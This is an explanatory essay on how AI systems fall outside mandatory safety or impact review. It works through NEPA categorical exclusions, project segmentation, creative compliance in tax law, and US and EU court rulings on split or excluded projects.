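# How AI systems get defined out of scope of mandatory safety review

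## What mandatory review is and the four ways out of it

Mandatory review is a risk assessment that a law or binding policy requires before or during a system's use. Governments have long required it for drugs, aircraft and dams. The European Union, the US federal government and several US states now require some version of it for certain AI systems. Every such rule has to specify what it covers. A system that falls outside the wording does not legally need review under that rule, however much harm it might do.

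The longest record of how such rules work in practice comes from the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which since 1970 has required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. Algorithmic impact assessments are the AI counterpart of these studies, and their designers took NEPA as a model. *The "Collections as ML Data" Checklist for Machine Learning & Cultural Heritage* (2022) quotes the reason given by Reisman and colleagues (2018), which is that NEPA ties public values to a procedure in which officials, experts and ordinary people can all weigh hard technical questions. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) argues for applying impact assessment to algorithms because it suits harms that are diffuse, uncertain and possibly new.

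### How a review regime works

The scope of a review regime is the set of systems, uses and actors that the rule covers. Legislators, or officials they have empowered, write the scope and attach a trigger, which is the fact that brings a particular case under review. For NEPA, the trigger is a "major Federal action" that significantly affects the environment. The Congressional Research Service's *National Environmental Policy Act* (2025) explains that "major Federal action" excludes projects with no or minimal federal funding and projects whose outcome the agency does not sufficiently control. AI laws use other triggers, such as the purpose a system serves, the amount of computation used to train a model, or the developer's revenue.

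The next step is screening, which means deciding whether a given case meets the trigger and how much study it needs. Very often, the party that would have to carry out the review makes this decision. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, determines whether NEPA applies to an action it proposes and then picks the level of review itself. It can do so with fairly little information. Under NEPA, as codified in govinfo's *Title 42*, an agency choosing a level of review may rely on any reliable data source. It need not commission new research unless that research is essential to a reasoned choice among alternatives and its cost and duration are reasonable.

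AI assessments have the same feature. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert, 2023) examined a completed Canadian assessment of a tool that reads employee reviews. The assessment opened with yes/no questions, including whether the stakes of the decision were very high, and left no room to elaborate. An official who wants the tool could tick "no" without lying. There are sound reasons to let the reviewed party screen itself, since it knows the system best and an outside office would have too many trivial cases to handle, but that party also has the most to gain from a "no".

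Exemptions come after screening, though in practice officials often decide both together. Legislators write most exemptions into the law. Under NEPA, for instance, an agency need not prepare any environmental document if doing so would clearly and fundamentally conflict with another statute, or if the agency has no discretion to consider the environment. Courts have also exempted agencies whose own statutes already require an equivalent process. A waiver is an exemption that an official grants case by case.

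If a case still requires assessment after all this, the interested party may again be the one who carries it out. Since 2023, NEPA has required agencies to let a project's sponsor draft the environmental study under agency supervision. A pipeline company can therefore draft the study of its own pipeline's effects on a river. The agency must evaluate the study independently and take responsibility for its contents.

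What happens after a bad result varies more than any other step. Some regulators can refuse permission. NEPA gives nobody that power, so an agency that finds serious harm may go ahead if it documents the harm properly. The Supreme Court, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, said the law prohibits only "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes a stronger design for AI, a "Human Impact Statement" that would include a substantive commitment against discrimination as well as a duty to follow a procedure. The proposal draws partly on California's environmental law.

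Courts can still rule that a review was flawed, but Congress has just limited what they can do about it. President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on December 3, 2026, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026). Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) reports that courts could previously cancel a project's approval over a flawed review, but can now only send the review back for correction while the project proceeds. Challengers have 150 days to sue, down from as long as six years, and they must have raised the issue during the public comment period.

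In *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, a critical memo on the October version of the bill, Bookbinder (2026) predicted that agencies would put minimal effort into reviews because a bad one would no longer put the project at risk. He conceded that the change is smaller than it looks, since courts had already grown reluctant to cancel permits over inadequate reviews. Even so, his point applies to any regime in which the reviewed party screens itself, because that party has less reason to take care when a wrong answer has milder consequences.

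### The three levels of NEPA review

NEPA sorts actions into three levels by how significant their effects are likely to be. Congress wrote the levels into the statute in 2023.

| Level | When an agency uses it | What the agency produces | Statutory limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical exclusion | The action belongs to a class that normally has no significant effect | No assessment and no impact statement | None on length or time |
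| Environmental assessment | The agency foresees no significant effect, or does not know whether there will be one | A concise public document, ending either in a finding of no significant impact or in a decision to prepare a full statement | 75 pages; one year |
| Environmental impact statement | A significant effect is reasonably foreseeable | A detailed study of effects and alternatives | 150 pages, or 300 for extraordinary complexity; two years |

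The agency can extend the deadlines, but the gap in burden between the top and bottom rows is still large. *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026), a study for the non-profit Clean Air Task Force, reports that an agency can finish a categorical exclusion in days or weeks. Categorical exclusions made up 91% of the roughly 32,000 energy-related reviews in the study's data. Zapatka and Landau caution that heavy use of exclusions is a success only if agencies apply them to the right actions.

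The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that advises agencies on NEPA, treats a categorical exclusion as a form of review rather than a way out of it in a notice in the Federal Register (2026). That is legally correct, because an agency that properly applies an exclusion has complied with NEPA. Agencies have also typically checked for "extraordinary circumstances", meaning features of the particular site that could make a normally harmless action harmful. But nobody writes an assessment, and agencies do not usually invite public comment when they apply an exclusion to a project. Most projects that go ahead without a study of their effects do so under categorical exclusions.

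Agencies can also create new categorical exclusions more easily than before. Guidance from 2010 required an agency basing a new exclusion on its past analyses to check, by monitoring, that the predictions in them had come true. The Council's replacement guidance of April 2026 drops that requirement and makes public comment on new exclusions optional, according to Harvard's environmental and energy law program (EELP). The December law also narrows what counts as a major federal action and creates new exclusions, according to *BAAJA and NEPA* (Johansson, 2026), which describes the Senate text that later became law. These exclusions cover, with qualifications, certain gas pipeline activities, geothermal tests and infrastructure repairs costing less than $10 million.

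### Four ways out, with one system

An invented example makes the exits easier to compare. Suppose a benefits agency buys an AI system that scores each new claim for the likelihood of fraud or error and ranks the claims for investigation. Investigators start at the top of the list. A claimant whose file they open waits several weeks longer for money. Suppose also that the law requires a risk assessment for any AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects a person's access to benefits. (US federal policy uses the same phrase, without defining it, in its test for "high-impact" AI.)

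A narrow definition is wording, or a reading of it, that leaves a system outside the rule altogether. The agency's lawyers could argue that the ranking system decides nothing, because it produces a list and a human investigator chooses whether to open a file and, later, whether to stop a payment. The strength of this argument depends on facts that the statute's wording can't settle, such as whether investigators ever open a file from the bottom half of the list. If the agency had registered the system as covered a year earlier, the new reading would be a reclassification, and the obvious check would be whether the software or its use had also changed.

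An exemption releases a system that the rule would otherwise cover. In this version, everyone agrees that the law covers the ranking system, but legislators had exempted fraud detection because they believed cheats could use a published assessment to beat the software. Or the agency head signs a waiver because an assessment would delay the launch. Exemptions tend to be the easiest way out to trace, since somebody had to enact or sign them.

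The agency could also split the deployment into parts too small or too limited to trigger review, which environmental lawyers call segmentation. If the law applied only above 10,000 claims a year, ten regional offices could each run a copy of the system on 9,000. Or the agency could assess the data-matching tool, the scoring model and the investigators' dashboard separately and find each one harmless, even though the delay to claimants comes from all three working together.

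Small pilots and staged reviews can be legitimate. A pilot lets a careful agency find mistakes before they affect everybody, and NEPA permits a practice called tiering, in which an agency studies a whole program first and then writes narrower studies of each project that refer back to the first study. Unlike splitting up a project to avoid review, tiering includes a review of the whole.

A categorical exclusion is a decision made in advance that a class of actions normally needs no full review. Officials might have put "tools that sort or route internal workload" on a low-risk list with email filters in mind, but the ranking system also sorts internal workload, so it qualifies. Because people may miss their rent while they wait, a check for extraordinary circumstances should keep the exclusion from applying, but only if the rule includes such a check and someone at the agency performs it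 honestly.

Exclusions and exemptions can look alike, but an exclusion should rest on evidence that the class is nearly always harmless, while legislators can grant an exemption for any reason they find sufficient. The distinction is less clear when Congress writes an exclusion into a statute, because then nobody has to show that the class normally has no significant effect.

### Exclusion, error, avoidance and non-compliance

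Suppose the agency's public register lists the ranking system as "not covered", without explanation. There are at least four possible reasons for that entry. It may be a lawful exclusion, where the rule, read as its drafters meant it and applied to true facts, does not cover the system. It may be a good-faith misreading, where officials described the system accurately but got the law wrong. It may be strategic avoidance, where the agency chose the system's design, description or timing to stay outside the rule. Or it may be non-compliance, where the rule covers the system on any fair reading and the agency skipped the review anyway.

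These categories combine whether the agency obeyed the text of the law with why it acted as it did. Avoidance is often legal. The agency that runs ten copies on 9,000 claims each may have fully obeyed the law, so a finding that it complied would not establish its motive.

The best evidence that an exclusion is lawful is the written record of the decision. An outsider who has the facts and the text of the rule should reach the same conclusion, and a reason written down at the time of the decision is much stronger evidence than one given after a journalist asks about it.

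Honest misreading should produce errors in both directions. Confused officials will sometimes review a system they could have skipped, and they will correct an entry once someone points out the mistake. If nearly every error spares the agency work, incentive probably plays some part. That doesn't prove deceit, because people can sincerely prefer the convenient reading.

Avoidance, when it can be seen at all, appears as behavior arranged to stay outside the rule. Systems cluster just under a size threshold, a description changes while the software stays the same, or an agency splits a project at some expense and for no operational reason. Each sign can also have an innocent explanation. For example, an official may have corrected the description after reading the guidance. Several signs together are stronger evidence than one. An internal message giving the reason would settle the matter,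 but such messages rarely become public.

Non-compliance is usually the simplest to establish, because a contract or payment record proves that the system is in use, and the deadline has passed without an assessment, a screening decision or a waiver.

An exclusion alone is weak evidence that anyone was trying to evade review. Categorical exclusions make up 91% of energy reviews, and most of them are presumably routine.

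The kinds of evidence available differ in how much they reveal about motive. Economic and legal theory can predict where people will avoid a rule, but it cannot show that anyone did. Court rulings examine individual cases in the most depth because the judge has the agency's own record, but litigants choose which cases are brought. Counts and audits cover thousands of decisions but give rates without reasons. Linking government AI inventories from one year to the next can reveal that a system changed category, and case reports by auditors, journalists and researchers sometimes explain why. The texts of AI laws establish which systems an agency or company could lawfully leave out, but only records of actual deployments can show whether any did so.

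## Theory: why rules are avoided at their boundaries

Many review laws impose the full burden of review once a system crosses a single threshold. Suppose a law covers systems that handle more than 10,000 cases a year. A company with 10,200 cases can avoid review by shedding 200 of them, while a company with 95,000 would have to split its system into ten. The first company has to change far less to avoid review, so avoidance is likely to be most common among companies that would otherwise be just above the threshold.

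### When avoidance pays

Consider a company that sells software for ranking job applicants. It can pay for the review, or it can try to move its product outside the rule by changing the design, the description or the way it sells the product. Let C be the full cost of review, including delay and any changes the review might force. Let r be the cost of reclassifying, which may be no more than a lawyer's memo and some new wording on a dashboard. Let p be the chance that a regulator or court rejects the reclassification, and F the penalty if that happens. A company that cares only about money will avoid review when

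r + pF < C

Suppose review costs a company $50,000, while reclassifying its system to avoid review costs $5,000 and carries a 10% chance of a $100,000 fine. Avoiding review then costs $15,000 on average, $35,000 less than review. To remove the incentive, legislators would have to raise the fine above $450,000, or the regulator would have to raise the chance of detection above 45%.

A regulator with few inspectors would normally want the larger fine. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, credits the economist Gary Becker with this strategy of rare enforcement and heavy sanctions. But a legal cap on fines prevents the regulator from using it. If the maximum fine is $20,000, a company that is certain to be caught pays $25,000 in all, half the cost of the review. Hiring more inspectors can't raise that amount, because the probability of being caught, p, is already 1.

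That result assumes that a company that pays the fine can still skip the review. If the regulator can also order the review, avoidance costs a company that is certain to be caught $75,000 and is no longer profitable. The order is a weaker deterrent when detection is uncertain, because only companies that get caught have to obey it. With the $20,000 cap, the regulator would still have to catch about 64% of avoiders to make avoidance unprofitable.

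F does not have to be a fine. For a public agency it may be a lawsuit, a suspended program or some embarrassment.

Repetition also lowers r. A legal argument that works for one product will often work for many others, so a large company can spread the cost of the first memo over all of them.

### Rules and standards

A vaguer law might seem harder to avoid. Legal scholars treat the choice between precise and vague laws as one between rules and standards. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) distinguishes the two by when the law gets its content. Lawmakers settle a rule's content in advance, and a court supplies much of a standard's content later, when it judges what someone did. A ban on dumping listed chemicals is a rule, while a ban on dumping "hazardous" chemicals is a standard. Under the second ban, a court must decide after the dumping whether the chemical was hazardous.

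Rules take more work to write than standards, since somebody has to study the chemicals first, but they take less work to follow and enforce. People are also more likely to obey the law when they can easily find out what it requires. Kaplow therefore prefers rules for conduct that recurs often, such as how dry cleaners dispose of their fluids, and standards for situations too varied to be worth studying beforehand. AI screening looks more like the dry cleaning case, because a large department may have to screen hundreds of systems, many of them alike. A bright line (a precise threshold that anyone can check) saves it from arguing about each one.

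Clear rules also help those who want to avoid them. Kaplow grants that in some fields, notably tax, specifying the law in detail in advance may backfire by making evasion easier, so uncertainty may be desirable. He adds that when parties report on themselves, a more precise law leads some of them to gather information only to work out how best to report what they were going to do anyway. Similarly, a company that screens its own products and knows that the threshold is 10,000 cases may put its effort into what counts as a case.

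A standard such as "any system likely to cause serious harm to applicants" sets no numerical threshold for companies to stay under. But an honest small company may not know whether its system is covered, and may pay for a review it did not need. The vagueness also does not last. Kaplow describes precedent as partially converting a standard into a rule. After a few rulings, lawyers know roughly where the line is and can advise their clients accordingly.

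His analysis suggests that a bright-line threshold will work well when cases are numerous and similar and the measured quantity is hard to manipulate. A hospital cannot easily disguise its number of beds, but a software company can quickly redefine what it counts as one "system".

### Creative compliance

McBarnet (2001), in *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, studied how people exploit precise wording in tax and accounting law. She interviewed lawyers, accountants and regulators, and drew on earlier research with Christopher Whelan. She calls the practice creative compliance, which means obeying the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. People who do it look for gaps in the wording, exemptions they can restructure themselves to fit, and rigid definitions and thresholds. In AI review, the nearest equivalents are narrow definitions, exemptions and piecemeal deployment.

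One of her examples concerns national insurance, a British payroll charge that did not apply to shares. Financial firms began paying part of their staff's salaries as large bonuses in shares, which staff could sell at once. The government extended the charge to any commodity traded on a recognised exchange. Firms then switched to fine wine, which was just as easy to turn into cash but was not traded on a recognised exchange.

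The "orphan subsidiary" of the 1980s was more elaborate. British law required a parent company to include its subsidiaries' debts and losses in its accounts. A company counted as a subsidiary if the parent owned more than half of its equity capital or controlled the composition of its board. So a parent that wanted to keep debts off its books could take exactly half the shares, have its bank take the other half, and let each side appoint half the directors. The new company met neither test, but the parent still won every important vote because each of its directors had two votes and each of the bank's had one.

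On this evidence, a well-advised party can work out from a bright-line threshold exactly how to avoid it, and moving the line after each scheme leads to another scheme. The inequality helps explain why people prefer avoidance to ignoring the law. McBarnet points out that a claim to have complied often succeeds because nobody contests it, and that a scheme that fails in court need not be branded a fraud, so both p and F are lower than for open defiance. Suppose that simply refusing the review carried a 20% chance of a $300,000 penalty. The expected cost would be $60,000, so the company with the applicant-ranking software would not save money by refusing, but it would still save money by reclassifying.

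### General anti-avoidance rules

Some tax systems have responded by adding a broad principle on top of the detailed rules. A general anti-avoidance rule typically lets the tax authority disregard an arrangement made mainly to gain a tax advantage, even if it fits the wording of every specific provision. Australia has such a rule, which McBarnet cites as an example of a "super-principle" that overrides literal compliance. British judges developed a related doctrine in the 1980s by looking at the substance of a transaction rather than its legal form. Parliament took a similar approach to orphan subsidiaries in 1989, when it adopted a much broader definition based on whether the parent dominated the other company in practice.

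If this approach works, legislators can keep bright-line rules that honest parties can rely on, without protecting a company that runs ten copies of one system to stay below the threshold. The principle raises p in the inequality for contrived arrangements and leaves most other people unaffected, but those with unusual but genuine arrangements near the line lose some certainty.

Proving purpose is hard, however. A company with ten regional offices has an ordinary reason to run ten regional copies of a system. Timing would also be a worse problem for safety review than it is for tax. A tax authority that strikes down a scheme after five years can still collect the money with interest, but a regulator that discovers just as late that a system needed review can no longer assess it before use, and the people it harmed may never be made whole. An anti-avoidance clause for AI would therefore have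 to take effect much sooner.

### Leaving the decision to the assessed party

McBarnet finds the weakness mainly in wording that is too rigid. Selbst (2021), writing about AI assessments in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, worries more about wording that is too loose. He gives these assessments two goals: to make developers think about harm early enough to change the design, and to leave a record from which policymakers can learn. Because only the developers have the necessary information, the law has to leave them some discretion, and he expects them to use it in ways that undermine the first goal.

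Firms can avoid a rule without any deliberate calculation. Selbst explains this through legal managerialism, an idea from organisational research. A firm restates a legal duty in terms of its own priorities, so that preventing discrimination becomes managing the risk of litigation. He draws on Lauren Edelman's research on how American employers responded to ambiguous discrimination laws. Employers set up offices and training courses that often had little substance but came to be treated as compliance, and judges eventually accepted them as evidence of it. Krawiec, in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, likewise finds little evidence that internal compliance structures reduce prohibited conduct.

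Most of this research concerns companies, but Selbst notes that public agencies also reframe policies, in their case around their primary mission. An agency whose mission is to stop fraud may sincerely see a fraud-detection tool as protecting honest claimants and never ask how the tool affects people it wrongly flags.

To leave less room for interpretation, he proposes that legislators set concrete minimum outcomes and specify in law which harms count, instead of leaving that to the assessor. He accepts that firms may then treat the minimum as the whole goal and see the regulator as an opponent. Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, compared impact assessments in five fields, including privacy and the environment, and concluded that the effects an assessment identifies depend crucially on the assessor's independence. They also point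 out that some harms come from several separately managed systems working together. An assessor who sees only one of those systems could honestly find nothing wrong.

Who interprets a rule mostly explains the apparent conflict between rigid and loose wording. In a tax dispute, an authority or a court makes the final decision on what a vague principle means, so the vagueness is a risk for the taxpayer. In self-screening, the company or agency interprets the vague term first, and often nobody checks its answer. "Principal basis", the undefined phrase in US federal AI policy, could be quite hard to exploit if an outside body applied it, but it is much easier to exploit when the agency that wants the system decides what it means.

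Selbst is more hopeful about the second goal, since even assessments done grudgingly give policymakers information they would otherwise lack. But systems outside the law's scope get no assessment, and there is usually no record of why they were left out unless the law requires a written reason.

### The case for exclusions

A law with no exclusions would also do harm. In *The Procedure Fetish* (2019), Nicholas Bagley, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argued that American lawyers tend to overestimate how much each extra procedural step makes agencies more legitimate and harder for industry to capture. He argued that extra steps take staff and time, that well-funded groups are often best placed to exploit them, and that delay protects existing arrangements even when those are bad. An agency that had to review every spelling checker would have fewer people to examine the systems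 that affect benefits.

The saving from an exclusion can be large. Suppose a government uses 900 systems of a generally harmless kind, and reviewing each one costs $50,000. Excluding the whole class saves $45 million. If two of the systems are dangerous, and each does $5 million of harm that a review would have prevented, the harm comes to $10 million and the public is still $35 million better off.

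Now suppose that agencies notice the exclusion and relabel ten dangerous systems to fit it. The class grows to 910, and reviewing all of it would cost $45.5 million. The twelve dangerous systems do $60 million of harm, so the exclusion now costs $14.5 million more than it saves. The dangerous share has risen from about 0.2% to 1.3%, which is above the break-even point of 1% (the cost of a review divided by the harm prevented by reviewing a dangerous system).

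Systems that move into an excluded class are unlikely to be typical of it. A review costs an owner most when the system has a problem, because the owner may have to redesign or cancel it. The owners of the systems that most need review therefore often have the most to gain from relabelling them. Officials may have had sound evidence that a class was harmless when they excluded it, but the exclusion can make that evidence out of date by attracting riskier systems.

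The calculation also depends on how well reviews work. If a review prevents only half of the harm, the break-even point doubles to 2% and the exclusion is worthwhile even with twelve dangerous systems in the class. Reviews might prevent less than half under a law like NEPA, which lets an agency go ahead after documenting a serious harm.

A brief check of every system can do better than reviewing them all or excluding them all. Suppose officials spend $2,000 checking each of the 910 systems and send 50 for full review, at a total cost of about $4.3 million. If this catches ten of the twelve dangerous systems, the other two still do $10 million of harm. The combined cost is about $14.3 million, much less than under either alternative. Environmental law's check for extraordinary circumstances is meant to work this way, although an official who wants a project approved would probably miss more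 of the dangerous cases.

An expensive review can reduce harm by giving people a reason to avoid it. Selbst describes an argument by the legal scholar Bradley Karkkainen that the cost of a full environmental study pushes parties to adopt practices regulators have already accepted, so that they qualify for a shorter assessment. Here r is the cost of making the project less harmful. Drafters should therefore try to ensure that the cheapest way to avoid full review is to make the project less harmful, and that changing only its label gains nothing.

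### What the inequality leaves open

The inequality identifies who has a reason to avoid review, but not how many do. Outsiders seldom know r or C for a particular system, and p is hard to estimate because successful avoidance rarely produces a case to count.

Some parties comply even when avoidance would benefit them. McBarnet recognises taxpayers who pay willingly and others who complain but still pay. Selbst cites pulp mills that spent heavily on reducing smells, though no law required it. He also cites trucking research, which found that firms with large fleets and well-known names were more likely to exceed legal requirements. Reputation may similarly discourage a famous AI developer from avoiding rules, but it may do little to restrain an obscure supplier of benefits software.

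McBarnet calls creative compliance pervasive among large companies. Her interviews and examples are good evidence of how the schemes worked, but they do not give a rate that applies to AI, where the sums at stake and the chances of detection may be quite different. Even a complete count of the systems just below a threshold would not measure avoidance, because it would include both systems that developers made smaller to stay under the threshold and systems that were always that size.

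## Court rulings: environmental projects split up or excluded

Since the 1980s, judges in the United States and the European Union have ruled on projects that a developer or agency had split up, excluded as a class, or described in a way that left them outside the law's scope. Their rulings produced tests for whether a division or exclusion is genuine or merely convenient. Changes to US law since 2023 have weakened several of those tests.

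### A logging road and its timber sales

In 1980 the US Forest Service proposed a gravel road through the Jersey Jack area of Idaho, national forest land between two protected wildernesses. The road would let buyers reach timber the Service intended to sell. The Service wrote an environmental assessment, the shorter kind of NEPA study, on the road alone and concluded that the road would have no significant impact. It then assessed timber sales one at a time and reached the same conclusion for each. No document examined the road and the logging together, and the Service never prepared a full environmental impact statement.

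Ranchers, outfitters and conservation groups sued. The trial judge sided with the Forest Service, reasoning that a combined study would require "needless speculation" about the timber sales. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed him in *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985). According to Hapke's (1985) article, also titled *Thomas v. Peterson*, this was the first appellate ruling to interpret the government's rule on connected actions.

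The Council on Environmental Quality had issued that rule in 1978. Two actions are "connected", and belong in the same study, if any of these is true:

- one action automatically triggers the other;
- one cannot go ahead unless the other happens first or at the same time;
- both are interdependent parts of a larger action and depend on it for their justification.

Buyers needed the road to remove the timber, and the Service would not have built it without the sales. In a similar dispute a year later, *Vance v. Block* (1986), the District of Montana repeated the appeals court's phrase for this relationship, "inextricably intertwined".

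The appeals judges also rejected the concern that the sales were too speculative to study, since they were certain enough to justify paying for a road. Studying them later would not have been an adequate substitute, because once the road was built, officials would be more likely to approve logging they might have rejected at the start. The court required an impact statement on the combined effects. It also halted construction until the Service had complied with a separate endangered species law, because the area lay in a recovery corridor for the gray wolf.

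Courts repeatedly heard cases about forest roads. The Environmental Law Reporter (1988) describes one in which the U.S. Forest Service had awarded contracts to rebuild a road before it wrote the environmental assessments. In another, the Service considered an access road that a timber company wanted separately from the logging it would serve, and applied a categorical exclusion to the road. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Alpine Lakes Protection Soc'y v. U.S. Forest Serv.*, the court held that the road's sole purpose was to serve the company's timber operations, so the Service had to count the effects of the logging when it decided whether the road needed an assessment. An action that looks harmless enough for an exclusion may therefore not qualify once the agency considers its purpose.

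### A pipeline upgrade in four parts

Neither the road nor the sales made sense without the other. Courts find it harder to judge projects whose parts are each of some use, such as a stretch of motorway that planners hope to extend. They then ask whether a part has "independent utility", meaning it would be worth building even if nobody built the rest.

The D.C. Circuit's *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2014) shows how the test works. Between 2010 and 2013, the Tennessee Gas Pipeline Company upgraded almost 200 miles of a pipeline that carries gas from Pennsylvania to New Jersey. It submitted the work to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) as four projects, and FERC reviewed each one separately. FERC found that the third project, with 40 miles of new pipe, would have no significant impact. Environmental groups said that this project alone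 cleared 265 acres of forest and that the four together permanently deforested 628 acres.

FERC relied on an earlier ruling in which the court let subway planners study a short line by itself after they abandoned a longer one. That ruling set four conditions for studying part of a project separately: the part must have sensible end points, have substantial independent utility, leave room to consider alternatives, and not irretrievably commit federal money to related projects. Only the first two were relevant to the pipeline.

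FERC argued that no end point for dividing the pipeline was more logical than another. The judges replied that, by that reasoning, FERC could have approved the pipeline in one-foot sections. The court had accepted a somewhat arbitrary end point in a highway case, but the judges said that case was different because 45% of the drivers on that road neither started nor finished their journeys there. Gas does not enter or leave the upgraded part of the pipeline between segments.

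FERC cited customer contracts for the capacity that each project added as evidence of independent utility. But FERC's own policy required the company to line up customers before building, so a segment of any length could have come with contracts. The third project was useful, but much of its value came from the first. The first project added 350,000 units of daily capacity with about 130 miles of pipe, while the third added 636,000 units with only 40 miles, nearly six times as much per mile. The company had told FERC that the earlier, more expensive work made the later expansion cheap, and it asked to combine the costs of the two projects when setting its rates.

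The timing of the projects decided the case. The first project was under construction when the company applied for the third, and FERC's review of the third overlapped with its reviews of the other two. The judges said a ten-year gap would have supported the opposite conclusion. A developer who can wait may therefore be able to split one project into several lawfully.

The company said it had not known at the outset that it would rebuild the whole line. The judges allowed that this might be true, but considered what FERC knew when it reviewed the third project. They ruled that there had been unlawful segmentation, though they did not find that anyone had intended to avoid review.

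In *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, the D.C. Circuit sent the case back to FERC, but the upgrade had been in service since the previous year, according to Courthouse News. Judge Brown agreed with the outcome but wrote separately that by then a ruling on segmentation could achieve little except a more thorough study of cumulative effects. She also objected that the challengers had raised the point late in the approval process. The majority thought the challengers could hardly have raised it earlier, when even the company said it did not know that more projects were coming.

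### Excluding forest clearance in advance

A categorical exclusion raises a different problem, because the agency exempts a whole class of projects from detailed environmental review before it knows what the individual projects will be. In 2003, after a severe fire season in 2000, the Forest Service created an exclusion for projects that clear flammable vegetation in national forests. A project qualified if it involved mechanical thinning on no more than 1,000 acres and controlled burning on no more than 4,500.

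The Sierra Club, an environmental group, challenged the exclusion itself and its use in a Californian forest. One of the three projects there, Grey Eagle, involved 984 acres of logging, 16 acres below the limit. The theory of thresholds would predict a size just under the limit, but the other two projects covered 412 and 513 acres, and the judges drew no conclusion about why Grey Eagle was that size.

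In *Sierra Club v. Bosworth* (2007), the Ninth Circuit rejected the Sierra Club's argument that every new exclusion needs its own impact statement. But before an agency creates an exclusion, its record must show that the class of projects has no significant effect, either individually or cumulatively.

The Forest Service's record fell short, partly because a senior official announced that he intended to create the exclusion before regional offices had sent the data he requested to support it. The data covered about 2,500 earlier projects. Twelve had caused significant effects, but officials did not work out what set those twelve apart or write the exclusion to keep similar projects out. Another 74 had caused damage such as temporary erosion, which the government called local and minor. The judges pointed out that the damage might not stay local if several projects shared a watershed.

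The exclusion capped each project at 1,000 acres but did not limit the number of projects, so it could have the same result as splitting up one very large project. The Service had scheduled at least fifteen projects in a single forest, covering more than 8,000 acres, and expected to treat over 1.2 million acres a year nationally. It conceded that it had never analysed the cumulative effects.

The court told the trial judge to bar further use of the exclusion until the Service had properly assessed its significance. Projects approved before the lawsuit could continue. Judge Kleinfeld agreed only reluctantly, because clearing brush near towns struck him as common sense and the exclusion covered less than half of one percent of federal land. But he found nothing in the government's brief or record to support his intuition, and said he had to decide on the record. The ruling was based on what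 the government could document, and the court did not find that the projects were harmful.

### The extraordinary circumstances override

The Council's regulations required agencies to provide for "extraordinary circumstances" even when an exclusion was valid. Once a project fits the excluded class, an official checks for features such as wetlands or endangered species habitat. If the project may significantly affect such a feature, the official must order an assessment or an impact statement.

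The strength of the override depends on how much discretion the official has at that last stage. Under the Forest Service's 1992 handbook, the presence of a listed feature required an assessment. In 2002, shortly before it created the fire exclusion, the Service changed the handbook so that a feature such as a wetland no longer ruled out an exclusion by itself, and officials would consider whether and how much the project would affect it.

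The Service said that the old rule had confused staff and the public, and that courts had read it to require study whenever a listed feature was present. The complaint is reasonable, since a project can be near a wetland without touching it. But the change also replaced a test that an outsider could check on a map with a judgment by the office that wanted the project. The court in *Bosworth* held that checking projects one by one could not replace a study of the exclusion as a whole, because an official looking at a single site may never see the cumulative effect. It did not rule on whether the looser override was lawful.

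Agencies also win these cases. In *Earth Island Institute v. Muldoon* (2023), the Ninth Circuit upheld an exclusion for tree-thinning projects in Yosemite National Park. The judges accepted that the projects, which amended a 2004 fire management plan, fitted an exclusion for minor changes to such plans.

### Size thresholds and a ring road in the EU

European judges have dealt with the same kinds of avoidance under the EU's 1985 directive on environmental assessment. The directive listed some projects that always needed assessment. For a second list, which included flood defences and peat extraction, each country could set thresholds or criteria. The directive also required countries to assess any project likely to have significant effects because of its nature, size or location. The EU's Court of Justice used that duty to limit countries' freedom over the second list.

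In the first major case, *Kraaijeveld* (C-72/95), a Dutch plan to reinforce a dyke would have cut a company off from the waterway its business depended on. Dutch law required assessment only for dykes at least five kilometres long with a cross-section of at least 250 square metres, and this one was smaller. In 1996 the Court held that the directive's term "flood-relief works" included work on dykes along waterways, and that changes to an existing dyke could count as well as a new one. It also held that a country may not set a threshold so high that practically all projects of one type are exempt from assessment, unless all the excluded projects, viewed as a whole, are unlikely to have significant effects. The Court left the Dutch judges to apply this test to the dyke.

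In *Commission v Ireland* (C-392/96), decided in 1999, the Court ruled against Ireland for using thresholds based only on size. Ireland required assessment of peat extraction from 50 hectares upwards and set similar limits for forestry and land reclamation. First, a small project can do serious harm in a sensitive place, and a size threshold will miss it. Second, several neighbouring projects, each below 50 hectares, could together destroy a bog without any assessment. The Court did not need to find that anyone had deliberately kept a project small. It noted that Ireland had not assessed a single peat project, although extraction had become mechanised and much more intensive.

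The Madrid ring road case, *Ecologistas en Acción* (C-142/07), involved both project splitting and a narrow definition. The city rebuilt its M-30 motorway, putting long stretches underground, through a series of separate projects. One argument for skipping assessment was that the directive did not mention urban roads. In 2008, when the tunnels were already in use, the Court held that the directive covered urban roads anyway, and that rebuilding a road could amount to constructing one if the work was extensive enough. It told the Spanish court to check whether the projects should be assessed together, considering how close and similar they were and how they interacted.

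In both the Irish and the Spanish cases, the Court said that splitting projects must not defeat the directive's purpose. The principle resembles a general anti-avoidance rule in tax law, except that it requires no proof of motive. Countries can keep numerical thresholds for ordinary cases, but a project below the threshold is not automatically exempt from assessment.

### How US scope narrowed after 2023

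In 2023 Congress added a definition of "major federal action" to the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) that is narrower than the one in the Council on Environmental Quality's 1978 regulations. The regulations had covered actions "potentially subject to" federal control and responsibility. The new definition requires "substantial" federal control and responsibility, and the agency decides whether an action meets that standard. It also excludes projects with minimal federal funding or involvement, certain loans, law enforcement actions and decisions over which an agency has no discretion. Congress did not specify how much funding counts as minimal.

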